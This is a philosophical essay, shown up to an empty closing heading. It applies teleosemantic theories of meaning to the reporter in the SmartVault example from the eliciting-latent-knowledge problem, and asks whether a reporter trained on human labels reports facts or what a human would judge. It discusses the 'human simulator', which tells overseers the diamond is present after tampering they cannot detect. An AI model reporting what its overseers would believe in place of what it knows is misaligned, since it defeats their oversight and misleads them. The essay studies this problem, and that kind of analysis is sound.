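# What a reporter trained on human labels means, according to teleosemantics

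## The reporter, its training, and theories that find meaning in history

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. It arises for AI models that predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Such a model may have worked out facts that the sensors don't show, and the problem is how to train it to report those facts when its trainers can't check them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

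Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a state of a brain or other system comes to be about something. These theories share the idea that a state's meaning depends on a history of selection. Christiano and colleagues describe a component called the reporter, which learns to answer questions by matching answers that humans have given. If that training is a kind of selection, teleosemantics should let us work out what the reporter's answers mean.

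### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building, full of sensors and actuators, that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the defences, so an AI does it. The AI's central component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will record next. People rate samples of forecast footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many sequences of actions for one whose forecast footage people would rate highly.

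This goes wrong when the footage doesn't match the facts. Some action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce footage that everybody likes. More cameras and more attentive raters would help. Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with that, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat the extra sensors too, and partly because it is odd to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

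But if the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because a fake will be standing on the pedestal, information about the swap must be somewhere in the computation that produced the forecast. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the swap (the quotation marks are theirs), and they propose to get at this information through a reporter. They picture the predictor as having two stages, one that works out what is going on and one that turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the first stage. It takes a question, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and answers in human language.

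The obvious way to train the reporter is to show people the video and the action sequence, ask them the question, and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. People would often be wrong about the complicated plans, so the training set contains only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the actuators and any tampering with a sensor is impossible to miss. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will also answer correctly in cases nobody can check.

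### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues work through the example with Bayes nets to see how that hope could fail. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. Given the values of some variables, one can compute how probable the values of the others are. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with one such net and the human with another. They grant that real models are messier, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so failure with a predictor this simple is enough to rule a method out.

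Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One reporter that training might produce is the direct translator. It searches the points in the predictor's inferred state until it finds the diamond, then answers with whichever of the human's values covers that point. Its answer does not depend on how the predicted video would look to a viewer.

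Training might equally produce the human simulator, which ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It uses only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the forecast of the rest of the video, which is much the same material the human labeller had. It runs the inference a human would make from this material and answers with the place where a person would think the diamond is.

A little notation makes the trouble plain. Write z for the state the predictor reaches, v for the footage and a for the actions. The direct translator computes a function T(z). The human simulator computes H(v, a), where H is whatever route a human takes from footage and actions to an answer. The label is also H(v, a), because a human produced it by looking at v and a. Training penalises any difference between the reporter's answer and the label. In the easy cases the human is right about the diamond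 and so, presumably, is the predictor, which means that T(z) = H(v, a) throughout. The penalty is then zero for both reporters on every example. (A mistaken label would break the tie in favour of the simulator, which would copy the mistake.)

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when no human could detect the tampering. Suppose the SmartVault finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect unknown to science, while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor must model both the theft and the corruption to forecast the footage correctly, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. A person watching the footage would see a diamond, so the human simulator answers that it is there. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two would result from gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

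For an example like this to count as a failure, they require that the model understand the question, that its answer be unambiguously wrong, and that the model know it is wrong. They think the simulator's "yes" qualifies, and they remark that facts of this sort are not "philosophically fraught". They are surely right about the diamond, but whether an answer is wrong also depends on what it means. The simulator's "yes" is false if it means that the diamond is there. If it means that a human would judge the diamond to be there, it is true, and the mistake was made by the people who took it for an answer to a different question.

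### Why correlation leaves no room for error

On the simplest causal theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Intuitively, the person's mind has produced a cat-representation by mistake. But the simple theory doesn't count this as a mistake, because paper caused the state and is therefore among the things it is about. The state's content is "cat or crumpled paper". The same reasoning applies to any apparent error, since whatever caused it becomes part of the content and makes the state correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

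A related problem concerns distance. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a dog brings about a brain state through a chain of causes, including a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and that causation alone gives no reason to pick the dog as what the state represents. They apply this point to machine learning, where researchers often call an internal state a representation because it correlates with something. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model.

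Both difficulties apply to the reporter. Its "yes" correlates with diamonds, but once the SmartVault is in use it may also correlate with very good fakes. A theory based on correlation would then give "yes" the content "diamond or very good fake", and every such answer would be true. There are also several links between the diamond and the answer, including the light, the footage and, during training, the judgement of a person watching the footage.

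### Function and what selection explains

Teleosemantics explains what a state means by what the state is for, rather than by what it correlates with. The model is biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The two almost always occur together, but pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Most teleosemanticists explain this difference by history. Hearts exist today partly because pumping blood helped earlier animals leave more descendants. The noise came with the pumping but doesn't help explain why hearts exist. A doctor can learn a lot from the noise through a stethoscope, but this use doesn't give the heart a new function.

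Karen Neander's 1991 definition makes this precise for physiology. An item in an organism has the function of doing whatever items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. The item need not be able to do this now. A diseased pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call it diseased. So an item can fall short of a standard set by causal facts about the past, not by anyone's wishes.

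Fred Dretske used this to explain how a representation can be wrong. On his definition, a state R indicates a condition C when, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication can't be mistaken, because a ring with nobody at the door doesn't indicate a visitor. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can keep its function when it fails to perform it, as the pineal gland shows, so a state can misrepresent by representing C when C is absent.

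Other teleosemantic theories explain a state's function differently. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published their theories in 1984, look to the benefits the state has brought, and Millikan in particular looks to whatever consumes the state and acts on it. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. All these theories improve on correlation in the same way, because only the history that produced the state can fix its content, and a fake that turns up later can't become part of that content. But this doesn't settle which of several things the state is supposed to track if they always went together during that history, as the diamond, the footage and the human's verdict did in the reporter's training.

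### Whether gradient descent is selection

This applies to the reporter only if training can confer functions. For each batch of examples, gradient descent computes how the penalty, called the loss, would change if each of the network's weights moved a little. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the network has its current weights because of how earlier, similar weights affected the loss.

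Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that training by gradient descent is a form of artificial selection, in which configurations that reduce error persist much as traits that increase fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes the weights to reduce error, which is an important difference. They don't think it affects their argument, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

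That reply overlooks a difference between biological selection and training. Selection favours what has already worked, whereas a gradient step makes a change because a calculation predicts that it will work, so a disposition has no record of success when it first appears in a network. The difference shrinks as training continues, because a disposition that raised the loss on later batches would tend to disappear, and one still present at the end has usually survived many rounds of correction.

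Philosophers have also argued for selection without offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau appealed to learning and Dretske to conditioning, and Justin Garson proposed to count the differential retention of some items over others as selection even where nothing gets copied. But the notion of selection needs limits. Larry Wright's early definition held that a thing's function is any effect that explains why the thing is there. It implied that if a man grips a live electric pole and can't let go because of the current, he grips it *in order to* let the current through. Training seems a much better case of selection, because it discriminates between rival dispositions according to their results and the current doesn't.

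Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), accept that training can give a state a function, as evolution and learning can. They hold that an internal state of a language model refers to something in the world when it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain, and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

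Humans chose the labels and the loss, so this account of the reporter's meaning already relies on human minds. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to explain from scratch how meaning can exist in a world of physical causes, since such an explanation can't presuppose meaningful thoughts. It matters less here because the human labellers have thoughts about diamonds before training begins, and the question is only what meaning the reporter gets from their labels through training.

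Philosophers disagree more sharply about whether to look to history at all. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that an AI system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, whether or not anyone understands the contribution. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because of minerals the Romans had no conception of, and on this proposal those minerals still had a function. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions would have that function even if its training had only ever rewarded it for predicting the next word. The abstract defends the proposal on the practical ground that people who study the insides of AI models mostly want to know how a part contributes to the job the model does now. This describes their interests fairly,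 but it leaves open whether those interests determine what a state means.

### What has the meaning, and what it might be

The question "What does the reporter's answer mean?" conflates questions about different things. One of these things is the English sentence "The diamond is on the pedestal", which already has a meaning that the reporter did not create. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes theories of how mental states get their meaning from theories of how words do, and argues that a language model's output can be meaningful because it depends on an existing language, whether or not the model has anything like a mind. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports a similar view from Mandelkern and Linzen, that words are strings with natural histories of referential use. On both views, the sentence is about a diamond whichever reporter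 prints it.

The sentence is also a signal from a particular device with its own training history. Suppose the reporter had no English and instead lit a green or red lamp, after training on labels in the same two colours. There would be no sentence to interpret, but we could still ask what the green lamp meant, as we ask what a bee's dance or an alarm call means. An answer in English may also have this kind of meaning, which might differ from what the sentence means in English. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who knows no French and pronounces French sentences phonetically. What the sentences mean when that person says them is a separate question from what they mean in French.

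Finally, the reporter has internal states, the patterns of activation that lead to its answer. In the human simulator, some of these might track the forecast footage and others the inferences a person would draw from it. In the direct translator, they might track the diamond. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise separate the contents of a model's internal states from the meaning of the outputs those states help to produce. Inferring the meaning of the signal directly from the states behind it, or the contents of those states directly from the signal, would be rash.

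The reporter's signal has three main candidate meanings. On the world reading, "the diamond is there" means that the diamond is there. On the human-judgement reading, it means that a human, given the same video and action sequence, would judge the diamond to be there. It might also mean that the predictor's own state represents the diamond as being there. The reporter would then be like a court interpreter, who does the job correctly by translating what the witness said, even when the witness is mistaken. This third reading assumes that the predictor's state has content of its own. The table shows whether the answer "the diamond is there" is true on each reading.

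| Situation | The diamond is there | A human would judge it to be there | The predictor's state has it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, footage clear | True | True | True |
| Undetectable swap, which the predictor has modelled | False | True | False |
| Undetectable swap, which the predictor has missed too | False | True | True |
| Diamond in place, but a camera fault makes it look stolen to a human, though not to the predictor | True | False | True |

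The labels alone can't decide between the candidates, because the candidates agree in the easy cases that make up the training set. Teleosemantics also appeals to the explanation of why training kept the dispositions it kept. The question is whether that explanation singles out one candidate for a reporter trained on human labels, and whether it singles out the same one for the direct translator and the human simulator.

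## The case that the answers mean what a human would judge

Christiano and colleagues remark that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because a human produced them. In their terms, the direct translator reports what the human should believe and the human simulator reports what the human would believe, but the labels record only what humans did believe. Christiano and colleagues don't offer this as a claim about meaning. But if the reporter's answers mean whatever training rewarded the reporter for getting right, their remark supports the view that the answers mean what a human would judge.

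Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers the most precise way to turn the remark into an argument. He explains content in terms of a task that a system performs and the internal states whose relations to the world enable the system to perform it. His account of tasks allows functions to come from learning, and it has a rule for deciding which of a behaviour's many effects is its function.

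### How an outcome becomes a function

Shea's first requirement is robustness. An outcome is robust if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions that affect success. For example, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder still reaches the nuts after slipping, in wind, and with a guard on the pole. A ball that shook constantly would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but that outcome isn't robust because the ball doesn't respond to any input. Small variations in an input don't count as different inputs. A mechanism that responds at both 20°C and 19.5°C has responded to one kind of input, whereas one that responds to warmth and to a rise in light has responded to two.

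The second requirement concerns why the system produces the outcome. An output F is a stabilised function of a system S if producing F has systematically done at least one of the following:

- contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F;
- contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F;
- contributed directly to the survival of S, where S is an organism.

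Shea lists these separately because a single broad formula like Larry Wright's counts too many things as functions. The word "systematically" excludes flukes. If an action happened to bring a reward once, and nothing explains why, that episode doesn't give the action a function.

Behaviour usually has a string of effects, and Shea holds that stabilisation picks out only one or a few of them. When a macaque reaches for a grape, it moves its arm and gets the grape. Both effects help to explain why the macaque keeps doing this, but only getting the grape contributes directly. The learning clause of the definition omits the word "directly", but the macaque seems meant to illustrate all three clauses, and Shea has already given learning as one of the processes that stabilise its reaching.

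His example of a function that comes from learning alone is a child who learns to clap. The child tries various ways of clapping, a parent smiles at some of them, and the child learns to clap in those ways and at suitable times. The clapping now has the stabilised function of making the parent smile, whatever the evolutionary history of clapping or smiles.

A task function is a robust outcome that is also either a stabilised function or something a designer intended the system to produce.

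### From a task to a content

Having a function doesn't by itself give something content. The child's clapping is *for* making the parent smile, but it doesn't follow that the clapping is *about* the smile. On Shea's theory, the internal states that have content are the ones that explain how a system performs its task, and in the simplest cases they explain this through the information they carry.

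Shea defines this information by probability. A state F of one thing carries information about a state G of another if P(G | F) ≠ P(G), that is, if G is more or less likely given F. For a system to exploit this correlation, the correlation must also hold for a single reason across the cases the system deals with. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Somebody who had learned to avoid green meat and therefore avoided green leaves would escape the toxin only by luck.

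Any internal state carries a lot of information in this sense, and most of it is irrelevant to the state's content. Shea counts only information that plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task. The usual example is the frog, whose retinal cells fire when a small dark thing moves past and so trigger a strike of the tongue. The correlation between the firing and small dark things helps to explain how frogs came to feed themselves this way, but its role is mediated, because the explanation works only if we add that small dark things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The correlation between the firing and nutritious flying objects explains the same success without that addition, so "nutritious flying object" is the better candidate for the content.

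How far out into the world the content reaches therefore depends on the task. The frog's task is to catch flies, and the most direct explanation of how it does so refers to flies. The content is therefore about flies, even though the firing also correlates with a pattern of light on the retina, perhaps more closely than with any fly. If the task had been to respond to patterns of light, the content would have been about the pattern on the retina.

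### What the reporter's training stabilised

Shea doesn't discuss anything like the reporter, so we have to infer how his theory applies to it. Doing so stretches the theory a little, because he built it for fairly simple states inside brains and networks and set aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. The closest thing the reporter has to one of those simple states is whatever internal state makes it print "yes".

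Agreement with the label is a robust outcome. By the end of training, the reporter gives the labelled answer for many videos that it can tell apart and many courses of events in the vault, including thefts and clumsy attempts at tampering. The survival clause of stabilisation doesn't apply because a reporter isn't an organism. The evolutionary clause hardly applies either, although a laboratory might train twenty reporters and copy only the best. If it chose by scores on labelled questions, agreement with the labels would again determine which reporter it copied.

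This leaves learning. Write θ for the reporter's weights, r(z; θ) for the answer it computes from the predictor's state z, y for the label, and ℓ for the penalty on a mismatch between answer and label. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇ℓ(r(z; θ), y),

where η sets the size of the step and ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the penalty fastest. The formula has no term for the diamond. The diamond does affect z, by way of the footage, so it affects what the reporter has to work with. But y is the standard against which training scores the answer, and the diamond can affect y only by affecting the person who writes the label. Suppose that we hold z and y fixed and take the diamond away. The weights change exactly as they would have done. If we leave the diamond where it is and reverse the label, the step pushes the answer the other way.

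Agreement with the label therefore seems to have the same role as the grape. The parallel isn't exact, because the macaque's arm movement leads to the grape, whereas being right about the diamond and agreeing with the label are relations that a single answer has to the diamond and to the label. Also, in the easy cases, an answer is right about the diamond whenever it agrees with the label, and vice versa, so one might doubt that training could favour either relation over the other.

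Jerry Fodor raised a similar doubt about frogs. He argued that if the flies and the small dark things in the frog's past were the same things, natural selection can't have favoured catching flies over catching small dark things. Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and that a causal explanation may cite one property and not another even if the two always occur together. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. By the same reasoning, the reporter's weights survived training because its answers agreed with the labels. Being right about the diamond would not have helped them survive without that agreement.

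The trainers used human labels only because people are reliable about diamonds in easy cases, but that reason needn't be part of the reporter's function. Shea separates the explanation of why a signal came to act as a reward from the explanation that fixes a function. In a typical learning experiment, a person comes to press a certain key when a certain image appears, because doing so earns points that will turn into money. The reward explains why the person now presses the key, and Shea says this explanation needn't cover why money reinforces behaviour. He even allows that a rat acquires a new task function when it learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres, although this does nothing for its survival and is an evolutionary disadvantage.

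If the reporter's task is to give the answers that people give, the correlation between "yes" and the human's judgement explains how it performs that task without any further fact about the diamond. The correlation between "yes" and the diamond helps explain it only together with the fact that people in the training cases judged the diamond to be there when it was. Its role is therefore indirect, like that of the small dark thing. Shea also gives a rough test for such cases, which picks the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger and most damage it if it were weaker. The test favours the human's judgement if people make mistakes in the training set, and gives a tie if they never do.

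This is the human-judgement reading at its strongest, and it makes the human simulator's "yes" after an undetectable theft true.

### Shea's own trained network

Shea's treatment of a neural network is awkward for this argument. ALCOVE, a small network from 1992, learns to categorise objects from features such as size and brightness. Shea supposes that training teaches it to sort objects of categories A and B into two boxes, by replacing connection weights that tend to sort objects incorrectly and keeping those that sort them correctly. He concludes that putting an object of category A into box A is a task function of the network, and that the output layer carries the information that the object belongs to category A and will go into box A. Something must have determined which sortings counted as correct during training, but Shea doesn't say that the output represents its verdict.

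Shea treats trained animals the same way. In experiments on the sense of number, animals learn that choosing the collection with more items brings a larger reward. The experimenter devises the rewards, and Shea takes this as a reason for confidence that the animals' internal states represent number, not as a reason to think they represent what the experimenter will reward.

One can reply that neither example contains a judge who might be mistaken. Shea stipulates that ALCOVE's training favours correct sorting, and in the animal experiments a fixed rule connects the number of objects with the reward. The reporter's training differs because it depends on a person who watches a video and forms an opinion, which can be wrong. But in the easy cases the opinion is always right, and it isn't obvious that the mere possibility of error is enough to make the reporter's answers about the person's judgement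 rather than the diamond. ALCOVE suggests that when feedback reliably follows some feature of the world, Shea is willing to describe the task in terms of that feature. A defender of the human-judgement reading needs a reason why Shea shouldn't do so here, and his remarks about directness supply one only if they override his own practice.

### Similar verdicts on language models

Large language models also learn from human verdicts, and several works have reached comparable conclusions about them. Grindrod describes a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a narrower task, that makes the model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true". He reports a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that this amounts to training the model to align its outputs with the state of the world. The step from the labels to the world is disputed. It holds if the labels are true, but the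 training procedure uses only the labels.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to the human-judgement reading. It argues that language models have trouble meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a suitable selection history. According to the paper, the internal features of a model that has only learned to predict text represent statistics about what occurs together. Fine-tuning then redirects representation "toward human beliefs", as people have expressed them in text and in annotations on the model's outputs.

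The claim about annotations applies to the SmartVault, since the reporter's training relies only on annotations, but the claim about text doesn't, since the predictor learns from camera footage. The paper adds that a system can be competent about worldly matters, at least where understanding is concerned, without representing the world. A human simulator might be an example. It would answer questions about the diamond correctly in nearly every ordinary case, but on this view its answers would still be about what people believe.

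Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, gives a fuller argument about where such training gets its connection to the world. He starts from the frog, whose ancestors lived or starved depending on whether they caught real flies. What selected the frog's ancestors and what the frog's states represent belong to the same world, and the frog deals with both through the same body. A language model's training separates the two. A person rating an answer for factual accuracy compares it with their own beliefs, and the model receives a single number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu writes that the rater is in contact with the world, and the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from the raters".

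He illustrates the dependence with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They would soon use words differently, because "outside" would now mean a place where they would die without protection. The model would keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trained it on the settlers' writing.

Cojocariu concludes that language models lack grounding, a connection between words and things. He thinks this connection comes from an organism's own encounters with the world, and that teleosemantics presupposes it without explaining it. He doesn't say that the model's outputs are about human judgements, and his argument doesn't imply it without the further premise that a state selected for satisfying a judge is about what the judge would think. He gives no reason to believe that premise, and someone who shares his view of grounding might well reject it.

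His objection also applies only partly to the reporter. The reporter draws on a predictor that learned from camera data, so not everything it works with began as text. But the standard its answers have to meet is borrowed, just as much as a language model's is.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) comes to a similar view from a different theory of meaning. Inferentialists explain a sentence's meaning by its role in reasoning rather than starting from a link between words and things. The paper argues that language models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback. Since these people could alter both at will, it concludes that nothing guarantees that the models represent the world. A teleosemanticist should accept that the models depend on people but resist the conclusion, because functions come from the feedback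 people actually gave. Even if those people could have given misleading feedback, that doesn't undo whatever function their honest feedback conferred, just as the frog's history is the same even though its ancestors could have lived among plastic flies.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model represents in the way that a scientific model represents its target. He answers that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that the model's makers construct. This is close to the human-judgement reading but differs from it because makers can count an output as appropriate without anyone believing it.

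The agreement among these works is some evidence, but weaker than it might seem. They use different theories of meaning and share only the observation that people stand between the model and the world during training. Nobody disputes that this is true of the reporter, but people disagree about whether it affects what its answers mean. Shea's requirement of directness gives a stronger reason to think so than any of the arguments about language models.

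### A judgement or a label

The argument has so far treated the human's judgement and the label as interchangeable, but they can differ. "A human would judge that the diamond is there" is about what a person would think, while "this label will be yes" is about an entry in a dataset. A labeller can form the right opinion and click the wrong button. Or if a software fault recorded "no" whenever a question ran onto a second line, the reporter would learn to answer "no" to long questions, whatever anyone thought about the diamond.

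Strictly applied, the argument from directness supports the claim about the label. The training step uses y, and the human's judgement and the diamond are both earlier causes of y. If the diamond is excluded because it makes a difference only through the label, so is the judgement. The example of the clapping child supports the same conclusion. Shea says the clapping's function is to make the parent smile, and he doesn't mention the approval that a smile normally expresses. A parent can smile without approving, and the smile would still reinforce the clapping.

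This result is awkward for the human-judgement reading. It also gives the reporter's answers a strange content. Nobody labels the answers once the SmartVault is in use, so "this label will be 'yes'" would usually be about a label that never exists. Amending it to "this would get the label 'yes' if it went through the labelling process" at least makes it coherent, and counts the software fault as part of what the answers are about.

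One way to argue that the answers mean what a human would judge is to look at what the labels have in common. They come from different people on different days, perhaps through different software, but in each case somebody watched a video and formed a view. Shea expects a good causal explanation to capture patterns across many events, which favours citing the judgement over citing each entry in the dataset. But in the easy cases, different people gave the same answer because the diamond was there for all of them to see. A preference for broader patterns may therefore favour the view that the answers are about whether the diamond is on the pedestal, rather than what a human would judge.

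Another defence appeals to indeterminacy. Shea accepts that a theory of content needn't draw every distinction that language can, and he says that the frog represents something "flyish", without choosing between flies and flying nutritious objects. If nobody ever clicked the wrong button during training, the reporter's "yes" might likewise be indeterminate between the human's judgement and the label. But nobody was wrong about the diamond during training either, so the same reasoning would make the content indeterminate between the diamond's presence, the judgement and the label.

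The most promising defence appeals to the reporter's internal states. Shea wants the contents of a system's states to fit together into a procedure that explains how the system performs its task. In ALCOVE, he assigns features to the input layer, individual objects to the middle layer and categories to the output layer, because this sequence explains how the network sorts. The human simulator's states would also form a sequence, from the footage and the actions, through the inferences a person would draw from them, to the person's conclusion. The human's judgement is the natural end of that sequence, and a software fault has no place in it. This gives a principled reason to stop at the human's judgement when assigning content, but only for the human simulator, because the direct translator doesn't go through a human's inferences from the footage.

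## The case that the answers are about the world

The direct translator never computes what a person would conclude from the footage, so it would be odd if its answers were about a person's conclusions. One could argue that its answers are about the diamond because of what the training selected for, or because of what the trainers intended to build. If either argument works, it also applies to the human simulator.

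### A link that runs through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière published the fullest version of the argument from training, applied to language models, in February 2026, almost three years after posting a first draft. On their account, referring to a thing requires carrying information about it and having the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet the first condition even though the models never come across a dog or a rainstorm. The models learn from text written by people who do, so the patterns in that text carry information about dogs and rainstorms.

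They compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. If such an indirect link is enough for people, it should be enough for a language model. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that people also have direct links to many things, and that a model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference.

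Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle for language models. People constantly talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is mostly not a problem for the reporter. Each of its labels is an answer to a question about one vault at one time, and in the easy cases a "yes" is excellent evidence of a diamond. The reporter's connection to the diamond is also more direct than any language model's, because the predictor works from camera footage.

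Suppose a jeweller teaches an apprentice to recognise diamonds by saying "yes" or "no" to stones she can identify with certainty. Years later the apprentice mistakes a new kind of imitation for a diamond, and the jeweller would have made the same mistake. We would say the apprentice was wrong, not that the apprentice had correctly reported what the jeweller would think, even though her verdicts were the only feedback. So, at least for people, answers learned by satisfying a judge aren't necessarily about the judge.

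But unlike the reporter, the apprentice already had the word "diamond" before the lessons, knew that jewellers make mistakes, and wanted to learn about stones. Perhaps the apprentice's verdicts are about diamonds because of these things, in which case the comparison doesn't carry over to the reporter. Coelho Mollo and Millière use testimony only to establish the informational link, and argue for the function separately.

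### Feedback that penalises falsehood

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Success at this depends only on text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

Their clearest example of how a model could get such a function is a simplified kind of fine-tuning. Judges compare pairs of responses and rank them only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable and responses like the rejected ones less so. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training selects internal states for carrying information about the world, because that information helps the model give true answers. A model that sometimes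 makes things up can still have states with this function, since a state can fail to perform its function.

This allows for mistakes by the model, but the example doesn't allow for mistakes by the judges. Real judges can only rank responses by what they believe is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the same training as satisfying "human preferences for truthfulness", which fits either reading of the reporter's answers.

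Williams is more explicit about why truth should be what counts. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. To decide which task the model has, Williams follows Shea and looks at what stabilised its dispositions. Pre-training, the initial training on text prediction, only compares the predicted token with the token that actually came next, so it doesn't detect when the likeliest continuation is false. Human raters do mark answers down for being false or incoherent. Williams concludes that training on their ratings selects against bad answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". This selection works through the raters and a second model that learns to predict their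 ratings, but he doesn't think these intermediate steps stop truth from being one of its causes.

Raters can also fail the test that Williams applies to pre-training. If a false answer convinces them, the procedure doesn't register its falsity, and raters who had missed the news from Poland would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Missing some falsehoods therefore can't be what disqualifies pre-training. Williams could make the weaker claim that when raters reject a false answer, its falsity is usually among the causes. This is plausible, but something similar holds for text. People write that Warsaw is the capital because it is, so a model that predicts "Kraków" is penalized partly because of a fact about Poland. The difference looks like one of degree. Raters are trying to judge whether an answer is true, whereas the writer of a text may be joking or telling a story.

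The reporter does well by this standard, because its labellers answer a plain factual question. But in one respect its training is more like text prediction than rating. People write the labels and a program compares the reporter's answers with them, so nobody reads the answers during training and objects to the false ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training of this general kind, in which a model learns to reproduce sample responses, could also establish functions that involve the world, but they say less about it and put more weight on judges who compare responses for accuracy.

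### Labels as stand-ins for facts

As a precaution, the trainers use only easy cases, which people answer correctly, and this strengthens the argument. We can write w for the fact about the diamond, "yes" if it is there and "no" if it isn't. A human still supplies each label y, but y = w throughout the training set.

The argument for the human-judgement reading relied on a thought experiment in which we remove the diamond but keep the label, and the weights change exactly as before. That is true of a single training step, but the trainers try to keep examples with a "yes" label and no diamond out of the training set. If they succeed, training never rewards a "yes" without a diamond, and this is by design. The trainers use labels the way an engineer uses a thermometer to adjust a thermostat. The engineer compares the thermostat only with the thermometer's reading, but we would still say that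 the thermostat's job is to respond to the temperature of the room, not to what the thermometer would show.

Shea's description of ALCOVE's task, in terms of the categories and not of whatever scored its sortings, fits this too.

The precaution relies on people being right in the easy cases, since Christiano and colleagues don't propose to check each label against the diamond. If people are occasionally wrong even there, the mistaken labels stay in the training set. The facts therefore affect the training only as far as the trainers are right about the labellers. This is a minor objection, since engineers can be wrong about thermometers too. A more serious problem is that when the precaution works, truth and agreement with people coincide perfectly. That explains why a reporter that agreed with the labels was also right about the diamond, but it doesn't show which of the two the training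 selected for.

The reporter's training could give its answers their meaning even though that training is modest and most of the system's abilities come from the predictor. Grindrod argued that, in language models, fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how much a procedure adds to a model's abilities doesn't affect whether it sets a standard that the model's states can meet or miss. This reply works well for the reporter, because the predictor has no output that answers a question until the trainers add one, however much information about the vault it contains.

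The diamond can also be connected to the answer without the labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes give a model's states the function of tracking whatever produced the data. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello and was never given the rules. Researchers found states inside it that encoded whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they switched a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to match the altered board. A predictor of camera footage might likewise keep track of objects because doing so helps it predict pixels.

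Coelho Mollo and Millière find this most plausible for games and other domains with strict rules, and they warn that a model that takes in images may still represent only patterns of pixels. But if the predictor's state is about the diamond, the direct translator could pass that content on, while the human simulator couldn't because it doesn't use that state. An argument that the simulator's answers are also about the diamond would have to appeal to the labels or to the trainers' purposes.

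### What the builders set out to make

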